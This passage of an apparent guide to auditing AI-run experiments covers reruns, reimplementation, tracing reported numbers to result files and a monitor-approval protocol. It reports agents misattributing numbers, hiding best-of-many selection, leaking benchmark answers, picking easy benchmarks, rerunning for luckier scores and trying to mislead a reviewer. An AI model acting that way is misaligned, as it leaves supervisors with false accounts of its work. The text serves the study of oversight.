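| Numbers did not come back | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 96 |

Of the 96 repositories, 28 (29%) were inconsistent. Among the 33 that reran successfully, 8 (24%) were inconsistent, and with so few cases the small difference could be luck. ReAgent's reading stage did much better on these eight, flagging seven of them.

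The mismatches can be hard to see from the results. One project estimated how much individual people benefit from a treatment. According to its report, adding each person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment as an input reduced the error from 0.1829 to 0.1539. The code instead used a technique based on an S-learner, a single model fitted to treated and untreated people together. Anyone who reused the idea in the report would be relying on an idea that the experiment had not tested.

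#### What an alarm or a pass is worth

*Beyond the Text* reports percentages for ReAgent's reading stage, from which the counts can be calculated. Recall was 82.14%, so ReAgent found 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories. Accuracy was 78.13%, so 75 of its 96 verdicts were right. The other 52 correct verdicts were therefore for consistent repositories, and ReAgent wrongly flagged the remaining 16 consistent ones.

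| | Actually inconsistent | Actually consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent raised an alarm | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| ReAgent passed the repository | 5 | 52 | 57 |

Of ReAgent's alarms, 59% were correct (23 of 39), and 9% of the repositories it passed were still inconsistent (5 of 57). Both verdicts are informative, since 29% of all the repositories were inconsistent, but neither is conclusive. An alarm is a reason to check the code, and someone with a lot at stake should also check a sample of the passes. The scoring was lenient, because an alarm counted as correct if the repository had any inconsistency, even if ReAgent had pointed to the wrong one.

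The researchers gave the same task to Codex, running on the same model, GPT-5.4. By the same calculation, Codex raised 66 alarms, of which 19 were real, and passed 30 repositories, of which 9 were inconsistent. A repository that Codex passed therefore had a 30% chance of being inconsistent, about the same as the rate among all 96 repositories. A third method, adapted from an earlier auditing framework, caught all 28 inconsistent repositories, but it flagged 94 of the 96. Some of these false alarms may come from a stricter standard for what counts as a problem, but they would take just as long to check.

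The value of an alarm also depends on how common inconsistencies are. If only 10% of projects were inconsistent and ReAgent's error rates stayed the same, about 28% of its alarms would be real, and 2.5% of the repositories it passed would be inconsistent. The study also covers only AutoSOTA's projects, so ReAgent could be better or worse at finding faults in other agents' projects.

#### A blocked rerun is not a mismatch

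ReAgent classifies reruns as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. One case shows why blocked runs need their own label. A project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, averaged or selected over a procedure with seven random seeds, and the rerun gave 30.66. The procedure needed a file of trained weights, but the file in the repository was a web page saved under the right name. ReAgent could run only the final evaluation stage, so the 30.66 came from a different procedure and was not evidence that the reported score was inflated.

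A rerun blocked by a missing file is evidence neither for nor against the original result. The result stays unchecked until someone finds the file, and the supervisor shouldn't count it as a pass just because the code looked fine. Published failure rates sometimes combine blocked reruns with results that failed to reproduce. In the *ScientistOne* audit, five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed when the researchers ran them alone, because they needed helper files that existed only in the original project folder.

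The person or agent doing the rerun can also cause a false mismatch. In another AutoSOTA project, Codex lacked the computing power for the full experiment, so it ran a simplified version and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the reported improvement from 99.31 to 99.42. ReAgent ran the official procedure and got 99.42. ReAgent's rules allow small repairs, such as correcting a file path, but no change to the method. A rerun with fewer training steps or a smaller dataset is a new experiment and should be reported as one.

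### Writing the code a second time

For a reimplementation, the supervisor gives the contract and the data to a person or agent who has not seen the first program, its results or the report. Agents that see the results may copy them, as Kohler and colleagues found in their early trials. The second programmer also lists every choice the contract left open.

Rewriting the whole experiment is rarely necessary. For the hospital, a second version of the training step might take 20 lines, and the two programs can share the code that loads the records. But a fault in the shared code affects both programs equally and won't make their results differ, so the supervisor has to test the loading code separately.

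Final scores are a poor way to compare the two programs. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point and the supervisor runs each program five times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.63 points (√(2/5)), so a real gap of one point could easily be mistaken for chance. With randomness switched off, the two programs should agree on a single training step to within rounding.

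#### Tracing a disagreement

When the programs disagree, the supervisor needs to find where they first part. Both programs start with the same parameters and receive the same batch of patients. If the step involves random numbers, both read them from one saved file. Each program then prints its intermediate values in order. For the three patients with gradients of 10, 0.5 and −0.5, the printout would look like this:

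| Stage | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the batch | 3 | 3 |
| Gradients that reach the clipping step | 3.33 | 10, 0.5, −0.5 |
| After clipping at 1 | 1 | 1, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Update, without noise | 1 | 0.33 |

The two programs first differ in the second row, where one has a single gradient and the other has three. This causes the later differences. Someone who had compared only the updates might have suspected the learning rate or the batch size.

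The supervisor then uses the contract to decide which program is right. The first program is wrong because it averages before clipping, which the contract's third line forbids. The second program could just as well have been at fault, so the supervisor shouldn't choose between them by accuracy or assume that the newer code is better.

Sometimes the contract allows both versions. Suppose it requires dividing each measurement by its standard deviation. By default, NumPy, a common Python library for calculation, computes the standard deviation with a divisor of n, while the machine learning library PyTorch uses n − 1. For the values 1, 2 and 3, NumPy gives 0.82 and PyTorch gives 1. With thousands of patients the difference almost disappears, so the supervisor can just note it. If the difference changes the result, the contract needs another line, and the report should mention that the finding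 depends on the choice.

The supervisor should save both programs before anyone corrects them. Once an agent has seen the other version and edited its own to match, the agreement between the two programs is no longer evidence that they are correct.

### Two programs, one mistake

The main objection to these checks is that people who work separately can still make the same mistake. Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random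 tests, and the researchers then ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. On a few inputs, eight failed at once. Some students who had never discussed the problem had made the same mistake, comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision that the specification required.

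A second program is still useful despite this result. About four in five of the individual failures occurred on inputs that all the other programs handled correctly, so a comparison would have exposed them. But agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than it would be if the programs failed independently.

Suppose one program in ten gets the clipping order wrong. If the mistakes are independent, two programs are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1 / 82, or about 1.2%. Now suppose instead that mistakes come only from misleading method descriptions, and that one description in ten misleads every programmer. Each program is still wrong 10% of the time, but the two always agree, so their agreement leaves the risk at 10%. Real projects fall between these two cases.

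#### Shared errors among language models

Language models may tend to make the same mistakes, because they learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

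Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. The 60% figure doesn't apply to code, since a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, but the finding gives no reason to expect better models to make more independent mistakes.

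Cases from research code fit the same pattern. In Kohler and colleagues' corruption example, all seven systems replaced the unusual estimator with something simpler, so a supervisor comparing any two of them could have seen the same kind of substitution in both. *ScientistOne* attributes the column-rearranging trick that three systems found separately to a loophole in the benchmark, but all three also ran on the same model, which may be part of the reason.

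Reviewers can also all miss the same problem. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a project whose final report dropped a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. Three audit agents checked the project, and none noticed the omission.

### Making the second program different

The usual remedy is to make the two versions less alike, most simply by using a model from another developer. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent carries out a study and a reviewer from another model family reruns it from its records before the agent revises the paper. All five final runs produced a paper whose results others can recompute, and a laptop could handle the computation. The arrangement is evidently practical, but five runs are too few to show how many extra errors the second family catches. Switching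 developers probably helps less than one would hope, given what the *Correlated Errors* study found about accurate models.

A person is likely to make mistakes that differ more from a model's than another model's would, though Knight and Leveson's programmers were all people and still made some of the same mistakes. It may be best for a specialist to rewrite the few lines that define the method and for agents to rewrite the rest.

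The third option is to change the formulation, so that the second program computes the same answer in a different way. For the hospital, the second program could process one patient at a time, computing each patient's gradient, clipping it and adding it to a running total. This is slow, but it makes the familiar mistake of clipping the batch average harmless, because the average of one gradient is that gradient. If two agents both made this mistake, their programs would then produce different results, and comparing them would expose the fault.

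Using a different formulation for the second program still can't correct a wrong contract. If the supervisor miscopied the formula from a paper, both programs will have the same error. When the method comes from a published source, one programmer can work from the source and the other from the contract. Their results may differ more often, and some of the differences will come from the contract.

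### Reviewers who ran the code

Independent reviewers also differ in what they do with the work, and a large experiment from November 2026 offers evidence on whether they need to run anything. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues had 936 research agents work for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories run by people. The agents published 936 studies with code and data, and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies trained or examined small open models so that other agents would have the resources to check the results. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

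One laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its text-only referees read the manuscript but not the code. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts with known flaws, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so an editor could learn little from an objection. The corrected manuscripts disclosed the limitation, and the agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

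A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had rated major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 rated minor. The referees had useful suspicions but couldn't tell which ones mattered without testing them on the data.

Some of the best catches needed no execution at all. When the referees were out of action because the journal's credit had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes:

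- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key;
- a prompt gave the model the very functions it was supposed to discover;
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

All three programs could have passed a rerun. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

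Times Higher Education reports that Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that running code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed, and that they expect stronger models to make fewer coding errors. The journal did not put the same submissions through both kinds of review, so its figures don't show how many more flaws running the code finds. The reviewers were also not very independent, since about two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots.

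Another limit of the guest editor's scripts was that they started from the deposited data. They could show that a conclusion didn't follow from those data, but if a fault in the original program had corrupted the data, the scripts would have used them anyway. More independent reviewers would not remove this limit.

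## Checking the report against what was run

If a rerun reproduces a reported score of 84%, it confirms only that score. The report may still give the wrong setting, describe a step that the code lacks, or credit the score to the wrong model. These errors can occur even when the code faithfully implements the intended method, so anyone who relies on the report has to compare its statements with the artifacts of the run.

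### Tracing a short passage

Suppose the hospital's agent writes this:

> We clipped each patient's gradient at 1 and trained for 4,000 steps. Over five runs, the private model averaged 84.1% accuracy on the test set, ahead of the older method's 82.3%.

A number should lead to a result file or a log line, a setting to the configuration that the run recorded, and a statement about the method to a function that the run called. For this passage, the checker might find the following:

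| Statement | Where to look | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped each patient's gradient | The training function, in the version that ran | The code averages the gradients first | Mismatched |
| Clipped at 1 | The settings saved by the run | C = 10 | Mismatched |
| 4,000 steps | The end of the training log | Step 4,000 | Supported |
| An average of 84.1% over five runs | The five result files | 81.4, 82.0, 82.3, 83.2 and 84.1, with an average of 82.6 | Wrong source |
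| Ahead of the older method | The results for both methods | 82.6 against 82.3 | Not supported |

The figure of 84.1 is the best run's score, not the average. With the correct average, the lead over the older method shrinks to 0.3 points. The five scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If the older method also had five runs and varies as much, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so these results don't show that the private model is better.

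For each number in the report, the checker has to match the details given with it to what was run: the model, the dataset, the measure and whether the number is an average. It also helps to list every run in the files and see which ones the report leaves out.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) distinguishes provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path to a source, from provenance soundness, which is whether the sources support the claims. If the agent had linked "84.1%" to the file for its best run, the claim would count towards coverage but fail on soundness.

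### Four faults that a paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, for faults that readers may not be able to see in a finished paper. They checked whether the agents chose easy benchmarks, leaked test data into training, misused metrics, or selected results after seeing the test scores. They invented a task to ensure that it was new to the language models. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and the system must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

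In the benchmark test, each system chose four of 20 datasets with no information about their difficulty. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order changed every time. AI Scientist-v2 spread its choices evenly until the researchers gave it the best existing score on each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels then rose from 18% to 47%.

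To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method without leakage should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But AI Scientist-v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs, after taking a smaller sample of the data or making up its own. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and neither resulting paper disclosed them.

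The metric test offered two equally valid measures of accuracy. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first. In 16 of 40 runs, AI Scientist-v2 reported something other than these two measures, such as training loss.

To test for the last fault, the researchers had each system's selection step choose the best of five finished experiments. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. AI Scientist-v2 never chose that experiment before the change but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Once test scores influence the choice of experiment, the chosen experiment's test score is no longer a fair estimate of how the method will do on new data.

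#### What the auditor could see

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for these faults in 200 cases of each kind, half of which contained the fault:

| The auditor received | Correct verdicts | Faults found | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. (A 2026 version of the study found slightly higher accuracy in both cases.) The logs and code helped most with leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%, because the code shows how the program divided the data. The researchers had planted some of the leakage and metric faults, and those may be easier to spot than natural ones. Even with every file, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. A current model would probably do better, but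 it would still need the files.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

The two systems that Luo and colleagues tested ran on models that newer ones have replaced. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) reports on newer agents in a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, where nine agents each tried to write 15 follow-up papers to recent work in the computational and physical sciences. An LLM judge running on GPT-6 Astra passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Eleven of those came from GPT-6 Astra itself, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. None of the other six agents' submissions passed.

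These pass rates depend heavily on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in the work of OpenAI's agents.

Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper agreed with the code, but only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values. In one case, a paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320. GPT-6 Astra failed 0% of the checks on agreement with the code, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and the six agents that passed nothing failed between 56% and 84%. In ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues compared agents that varied about as much in how often their papers misdescribed the files.

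#### How misattribution differs from fabrication

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 211 reported results in their sample, 53 lacked support in the agent's files. Six had no source, and the other 47 were misattributed, meaning the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

| In the paper | In the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from another run |
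| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity |
| An overhead of 1.57 times for a quantum circuit | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

The sample deliberately included extra numbers that looked easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. Their corrected figures also suggest that between a quarter and a third of all reported results lacked support.

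A fabricated number did not come from any experiment, whereas a misattributed number is a real output with the wrong description. Both mislead the reader. Better record-keeping can prevent most misattribution, but it will not stop an agent from inventing results. The six numbers without a source do not prove that an agent made them up, because it may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

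Searching the files for the number is a poor test for either problem. Result files contain so many numbers that 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims passed this test. When the researchers altered reported values to make them certainly wrong, 88% still matched something in the files.

#### Matching the words as well as the value

Their own checker therefore compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on the matching value in the files. If C is the set of words in the paper and E is the set of words in the label and file name, the score is

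|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose the words around 84.1% are "private", "model", "test", "set" and "accuracy", and the files contain 0.841 under the label "private test accuracy". Three of the five words are shared, so the score is 3 / (√5 × √5) = 0.6, above the checker's threshold of 0.12. To guard against coincidence, the checker also scores up to ten nearby values, such as 83.9% and 84.3%, and certifies 84.1% only if it scores higher than all of them.

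Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. It certified only about a quarter of the results in a set of papers held back for testing, and most of the uncertified results were traceable too. An uncertified number is therefore worth checking, but the lack of certification isn't evidence that it is wrong. The checker can also certify a misattributed number. For example, if the 0.841 were labelled "baseline test accuracy", it would share two words out of six and score 0.37, still above the threshold.

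Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work well together. On claims not used to tune them, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's. The LLM judge had rated Opus 5.5 almost as highly as Sol, but it examined only two or three numbers per paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly and is less careful with the rest, though they haven't confirmed this. Anyone checking a report by hand should include some numbers from the running text and the appendix.

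### The best of many runs

A correctly sourced and described number can still mislead if the report doesn't explain how the agent chose it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Recent frontier models had to discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

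The agents' own reports were more favourable. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who summarise Owen's full report, the agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that the selection was deliberate. Without it, little of the claimed improvement remained. InnovationEval has so far used only one human technique for comparison, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

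Picking the best of several runs can make a method appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose an agent runs the same method ten times, and chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. If the agent picks the best run separately for each of five datasets, the average score over the datasets also rises by about 1.5 points. Choosing a single run for all five would raise it by only about 0.7, because a run that scores high by chance on one dataset often scores low on another.

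Some misreported scores may be mix-ups rather than deliberate selection. In the *ScientistOne* audit, four AI Scientist-v2 papers took their scores from the wrong version of the program, and one of them reported a score 4.7% worse than its own program achieved.

Agents can also select among methods. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished conference papers and the original authors reviewed the results. One reviewer, David Africa, thought the findings clearly came from choices made after the fact. This is one person's impression of a small experiment, but a reader can use a project's launch records to confirm or refute such a suspicion.

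The supervisor should count the runs in those records and compare the total with the report. If the agent tried ten runs and reported one, it should report the average of all ten or run the chosen version again with new random seeds. Repeating it with the old seed would only reproduce the lucky score. The rival method should also get the same number of attempts.

### Reports that carry their own sources

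Some research agents now record the source of each statement as they write. In the system that *ScientistOne* describes, the writing model attaches a tag to every sentence that contains a number, such as `experimental_log.md:212` for line 212 of the experimental log. A program then checks that the number in the sentence agrees with the number on that line to within 5%. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims passed. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the program, which in one case treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result. At most four were real mismatches.

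This makes checking much faster, but a pass rate of 98% doesn't mean that 98% of the numbers are right. With a 5% margin, an accuracy of 84% could appear in the paper as 88%, and many published improvements are smaller than that. The tag can also point to a line about the wrong run. The log itself is a Markdown file, a format that agents often use for notes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues excluded such files from their evidence because a number in an agent's notes doesn't show that an experiment produced it. If an agent wrote the log, the checker has to trace the number past the log to the raw output.

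Tags on numbers also don't help check the rest of the text. One of the 15 papers described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but its program was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Other papers contained exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which the system's checks did not fully catch.

#### A method section written before the results

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a different approach from Anthropic. Their agents look for ways to train models to behave better, for example by deceiving users less often. Each attempt goes through these steps:

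1. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 chooses a method and writes a short paper about it without any results. The paper states the training objective, the data and how the agent made them, and the training settings.
2. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, compares the paper with the code. It rejects the method if the code does anything materially different, or if the paper omits a detail that a reader would need to repeat the run.
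3. The monitor's approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits the code, it must ask again, and the scoring program refuses anything without approval.
4. The agent trains the model, and the original description goes out unchanged alongside the result.

The agent therefore can't adjust its account of the method after seeing the score, or change the code between the check and the run. A supervisor can do something similar with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The hash changes if anyone alters even one character of the file.

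Another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and the researchers excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which they confirmed it. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. To limit the effect of luck among the remaining methods, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark that the agents had never seen to choose a winner from the leading methods, then tested the winner in an audit that was not used to choose it.

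The 2.4% is the rate of detected cheating, which doesn't include honest mismatches between paper and code. The agents and the monitors run on the same model, so they may miss the same problems. And because the agent writes the description itself, the monitor can't check whether the method is the one a supervisor wanted.

### When the report changes to fit the code

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer research agent from Google that repairs mismatches at the end of a project. One agent compares the code with the manuscript and lists the differences, and a writing agent then corrects the method section. With this step, all 49 papers matched their code, compared with 38 without it.

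The corrected papers are more accurate, but the code and the experiment stay the same. If the hospital's agent made this kind of repair, its report would read "We averaged the gradients and clipped the average at 10." Every statement about the method would then match the code, but the patients would still lack the privacy protection that the supervisor asked for. The report would be even worse if the agent corrected only the method section and left a promise of privacy in the title.

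ScientistTwo is designed to change its ideas as results come in, so a difference between its first idea and its final paper isn't necessarily a fault. But the score of 49 out of 49 comes only from comparing the paper with the code, so it doesn't show whether every original idea was properly tested.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, give an example of what can get lost. An AI Scientist-v2 project proposed an addition to an existing model, but the code replaced the model altogether. A good score for the replacement would be no evidence that the addition works. Wang and colleagues don't count a documented change of design as a mismatch if the agent updates the method description and the conclusion to fit. That is a sensible rule for judging a finished paper. A supervisor who approved the original idea also needs to know whether anyone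 tested it, so the code has to be compared with the original plan as well as with the report:

| Code and original plan | Report and code | What the supervisor has |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The planned experiment, correctly described |
| Agree | Disagree | The planned experiment, with a report that needs correcting |
| Disagree | Agree | A different experiment, correctly described, and an untested plan |
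| Disagree | Disagree | Possibly a perfect description of an experiment that nobody ran |

The last case is the easiest to miss. If the agent writes its report from the plan, anyone who compares only the report and the plan will find nothing wrong.

When the code differs from the plan, the supervisor can have the agent correct the code and rerun it. The supervisor can also keep the result as a separate experiment, provided the deviation log records the change and the report states that the planned method has not been tested.

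### Which records to keep

These comparisons require records, and many systems keep too few. To verify 114 claims from three research agents, Wang and colleagues needed to confirm that the code that ran was the method described. They found only two definite mismatches, but the records were too incomplete to settle another 86 claims. Such claims are of little use to a supervisor, even if they are true. Wang and colleagues' own system, which stores this information as it works, had one mismatch and seven unverifiable claims out of 122. They designed it with such audits in mind, so the comparison favours it.

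For most machine learning experiments, these records would be enough:

| Record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The original method description and every dated revision | Whether the planned idea had a test |
| The exact version of the code behind each run | Statements about the method |
| The launch command, final settings, random seeds and software versions | Reported settings |
| A fingerprint and row count for each data file | Whether the run used all the intended data |
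| Logs and raw results from every run, including failed and discarded ones | Reported numbers and selection among runs |
| The model's prediction for each test example | The metric, by recalculating it |
| The script that fills in the report's tables | The path from the result files to the report |

Ding and colleagues also look for a statement of how a system selected the results it reported. The supervisor should ask for the selection rule before the first run, because an agent that has seen the scores can easily find a reason for its choice. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit or delete the records.

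A checker can match a clearly labelled result, such as `private_test_accuracy_mean`, to a sentence in the report much more easily than one labelled `acc2`. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having a script insert numbers from the result files instead of letting the agent retype them. They expect this would remove most of the misattribution they found. The script could still take a number from the baseline's file by mistake, but the supervisor can find that error by reading one line of code, and correcting that line fixes the number everywhere it appears.

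## Deciding what an AI-run experiment shows

A supervisor who has read the code, tested it, rerun it and traced the report to its files still can't be certain that the experiment tested the intended idea, because every check misses something. The supervisor has to allow for some chance that the code departs from the intended method when deciding what to believe about the idea.

### How divergence weakens a result

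Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory gives its agents 1,000 ideas, of which 300 really work. With faithful code, experiments succeed for 80% of the ideas that work and 5% of those that don't. Unfaithful code tests something else, so its outcome doesn't depend on whether the idea works. Assume it succeeds 20% of the time.

If all the code is faithful, 240 of the 300 working ideas succeed in their experiments, along with 35 of the 700 others. An idea that succeeds therefore has a probability of 240 / 275 = 0.87 of working. Of the 725 ideas that fail, 60 work, so an idea that fails has a probability of 60 / 725 = 0.08 of working.

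Now suppose a quarter of the code is unfaithful. A working idea succeeds with probability

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

and an idea that doesn't work succeeds with probability

0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.0875

That makes 195 successes from working ideas and about 61 from the rest. A success now raises the probability that an idea works from 0.30 to only 0.76, and a failure lowers it to only 0.14.

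| Share of code that is unfaithful | Probability that the idea works, after a success | Probability that the idea works, after a failure | Working ideas that fail, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.08 | 60 |
| A quarter | 0.76 | 0.14 | 105 |
| Half | 0.63 | 0.20 | 150 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 | 240 |

As divergence becomes more common, both probabilities move back towards 0.30, which is where they would be if nobody had run an experiment.

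The kind of divergence also matters. Code that leaks test data into training succeeds far too often. If the unfaithful quarter succeeds 60% of the time, a success raises the probability to only 0.63, while a failure still lowers it to 0.12. Code with a disconnected component may never succeed. If so, a success is as convincing as it would be if all the code were faithful, at 0.87, but a failure leaves the probability at 0.15.

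An imperfect check still helps a lot. If a reviewer catches 80% of the unfaithful programs and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones, only 7% of the programs that pass are unfaithful, and the probabilities recover to 0.84 and 0.10.

### Ideas discarded by mistake

When a quarter of the code is unfaithful, the laboratory gets 26 more false successes and discards 45 more working ideas than it would with faithful code. Somebody will probably discover the false successes eventually by trying to use them. But nobody tries to use a discarded idea, and because most ideas fail anyway, one more failure gives nobody a reason to look for a coding error.

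Checking only the successes, even if all 256 were checked perfectly, would miss the 105 working ideas among the failures. Unfaithful code caused 60 of those failures, and correcting and rerunning it would rescue about 48 ideas. Finding them would mean checking all 744 failures, or about 15 for each idea rescued. It makes more sense to start with a quick test. Before dropping an idea, the supervisor can have the agent run the same program on a problem where the method should easily outperform the alternatives. If it fails there too, the code is the first thing to check.

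A failed experiment can also mislead when its code has no error. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, had coding agents look for a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the light they produce in a simulated detector. One good measure is the share of an event's light that arrives within about a nanosecond of the first flash. In one version of the task, all five agents calculated such a share, but four tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more. Because these windows were too long, the four agents saw weak separation (0.55 to 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and moved on to other measures.

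### How much checking a result deserves

It isn't practical to write a second program for every experiment, so the supervisor has to decide which results deserve the most work.

How much checking a result needs depends partly on how it will be used. In the example, 50 of the 256 successes, or about 20%, come from unfaithful code. Suppose a team would waste 60 working days building on one of these, and a check catches 80% of such results. The check then saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 60, or almost 10 days on average, so it is worth several days of somebody's time. If the result only decides what the agent tries next that afternoon, a look at the settings is enough. Some losses, such as a breach of the hospital patients' privacy, can't be measured in working days.

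Surprising results also deserve more suspicion. If only 2% of ideas of a certain kind work, and the other values stay the same, half of all successes come from unfaithful code. If 90% work, about half of the failures come from unfaithful code. But people already tend to look harder at surprises, so the supervisor should decide before seeing the result how much to check it. Otherwise an important but expected result may go unchecked.

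A trustworthy outside score can replace some of the reading. If an agent's task is to make a program faster without changing its output, the supervisor can time the new version and compare the outputs, and it may not matter how the agent did it. The score doesn't confirm the agent's explanation, however. DeepScientist's scores were mostly right, but its method sections were mostly wrong. The score also has to measure what the supervisor cares about. Anyone can test the hospital's model on new patients, but its accuracy on them doesn't show whether it protects the earlier patients.

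The last consideration is whether later work builds on the result. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematics results on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. In experiments, the parts that later work reuses are usually the scoring script, the data preparation and the baseline. An error in one of these can spoil every result that uses it.

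| Result | Checks worth making |
|---|---|
| A trial run that guides the agent's next step | Recorded settings and one or two quick tests |
| A failure that would end work on a promising idea | A reading of the lines that define the method, and a run on a problem the method should solve |
| A scoring script that many experiments share | Hand-worked cases and a second version written separately |
| A promise of privacy to patients | Tests of every line of the contract, a specialist's reading and an attack on the trained model |

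### A six-step scale, tried on the hospital's code

A reader who wasn't involved in the project needs some way to know which checks took place. Barnes proposes a six-level scale called the PROOF Ladder, for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. It borrows from a scheme that companies use to make sure nobody has tampered with their software. The hospital's swapped clipping makes a good test of it:

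| Level | What it requires | Could the swapped code pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Version control, and tests that cover nearly all the code | Yes, if the tests use small gradients |
| 2. Published | Public data and a statement of how the researchers used and controlled AI | Yes |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions for regenerating the results, ideally byte for byte, which the authors have followed themselves | Yes |
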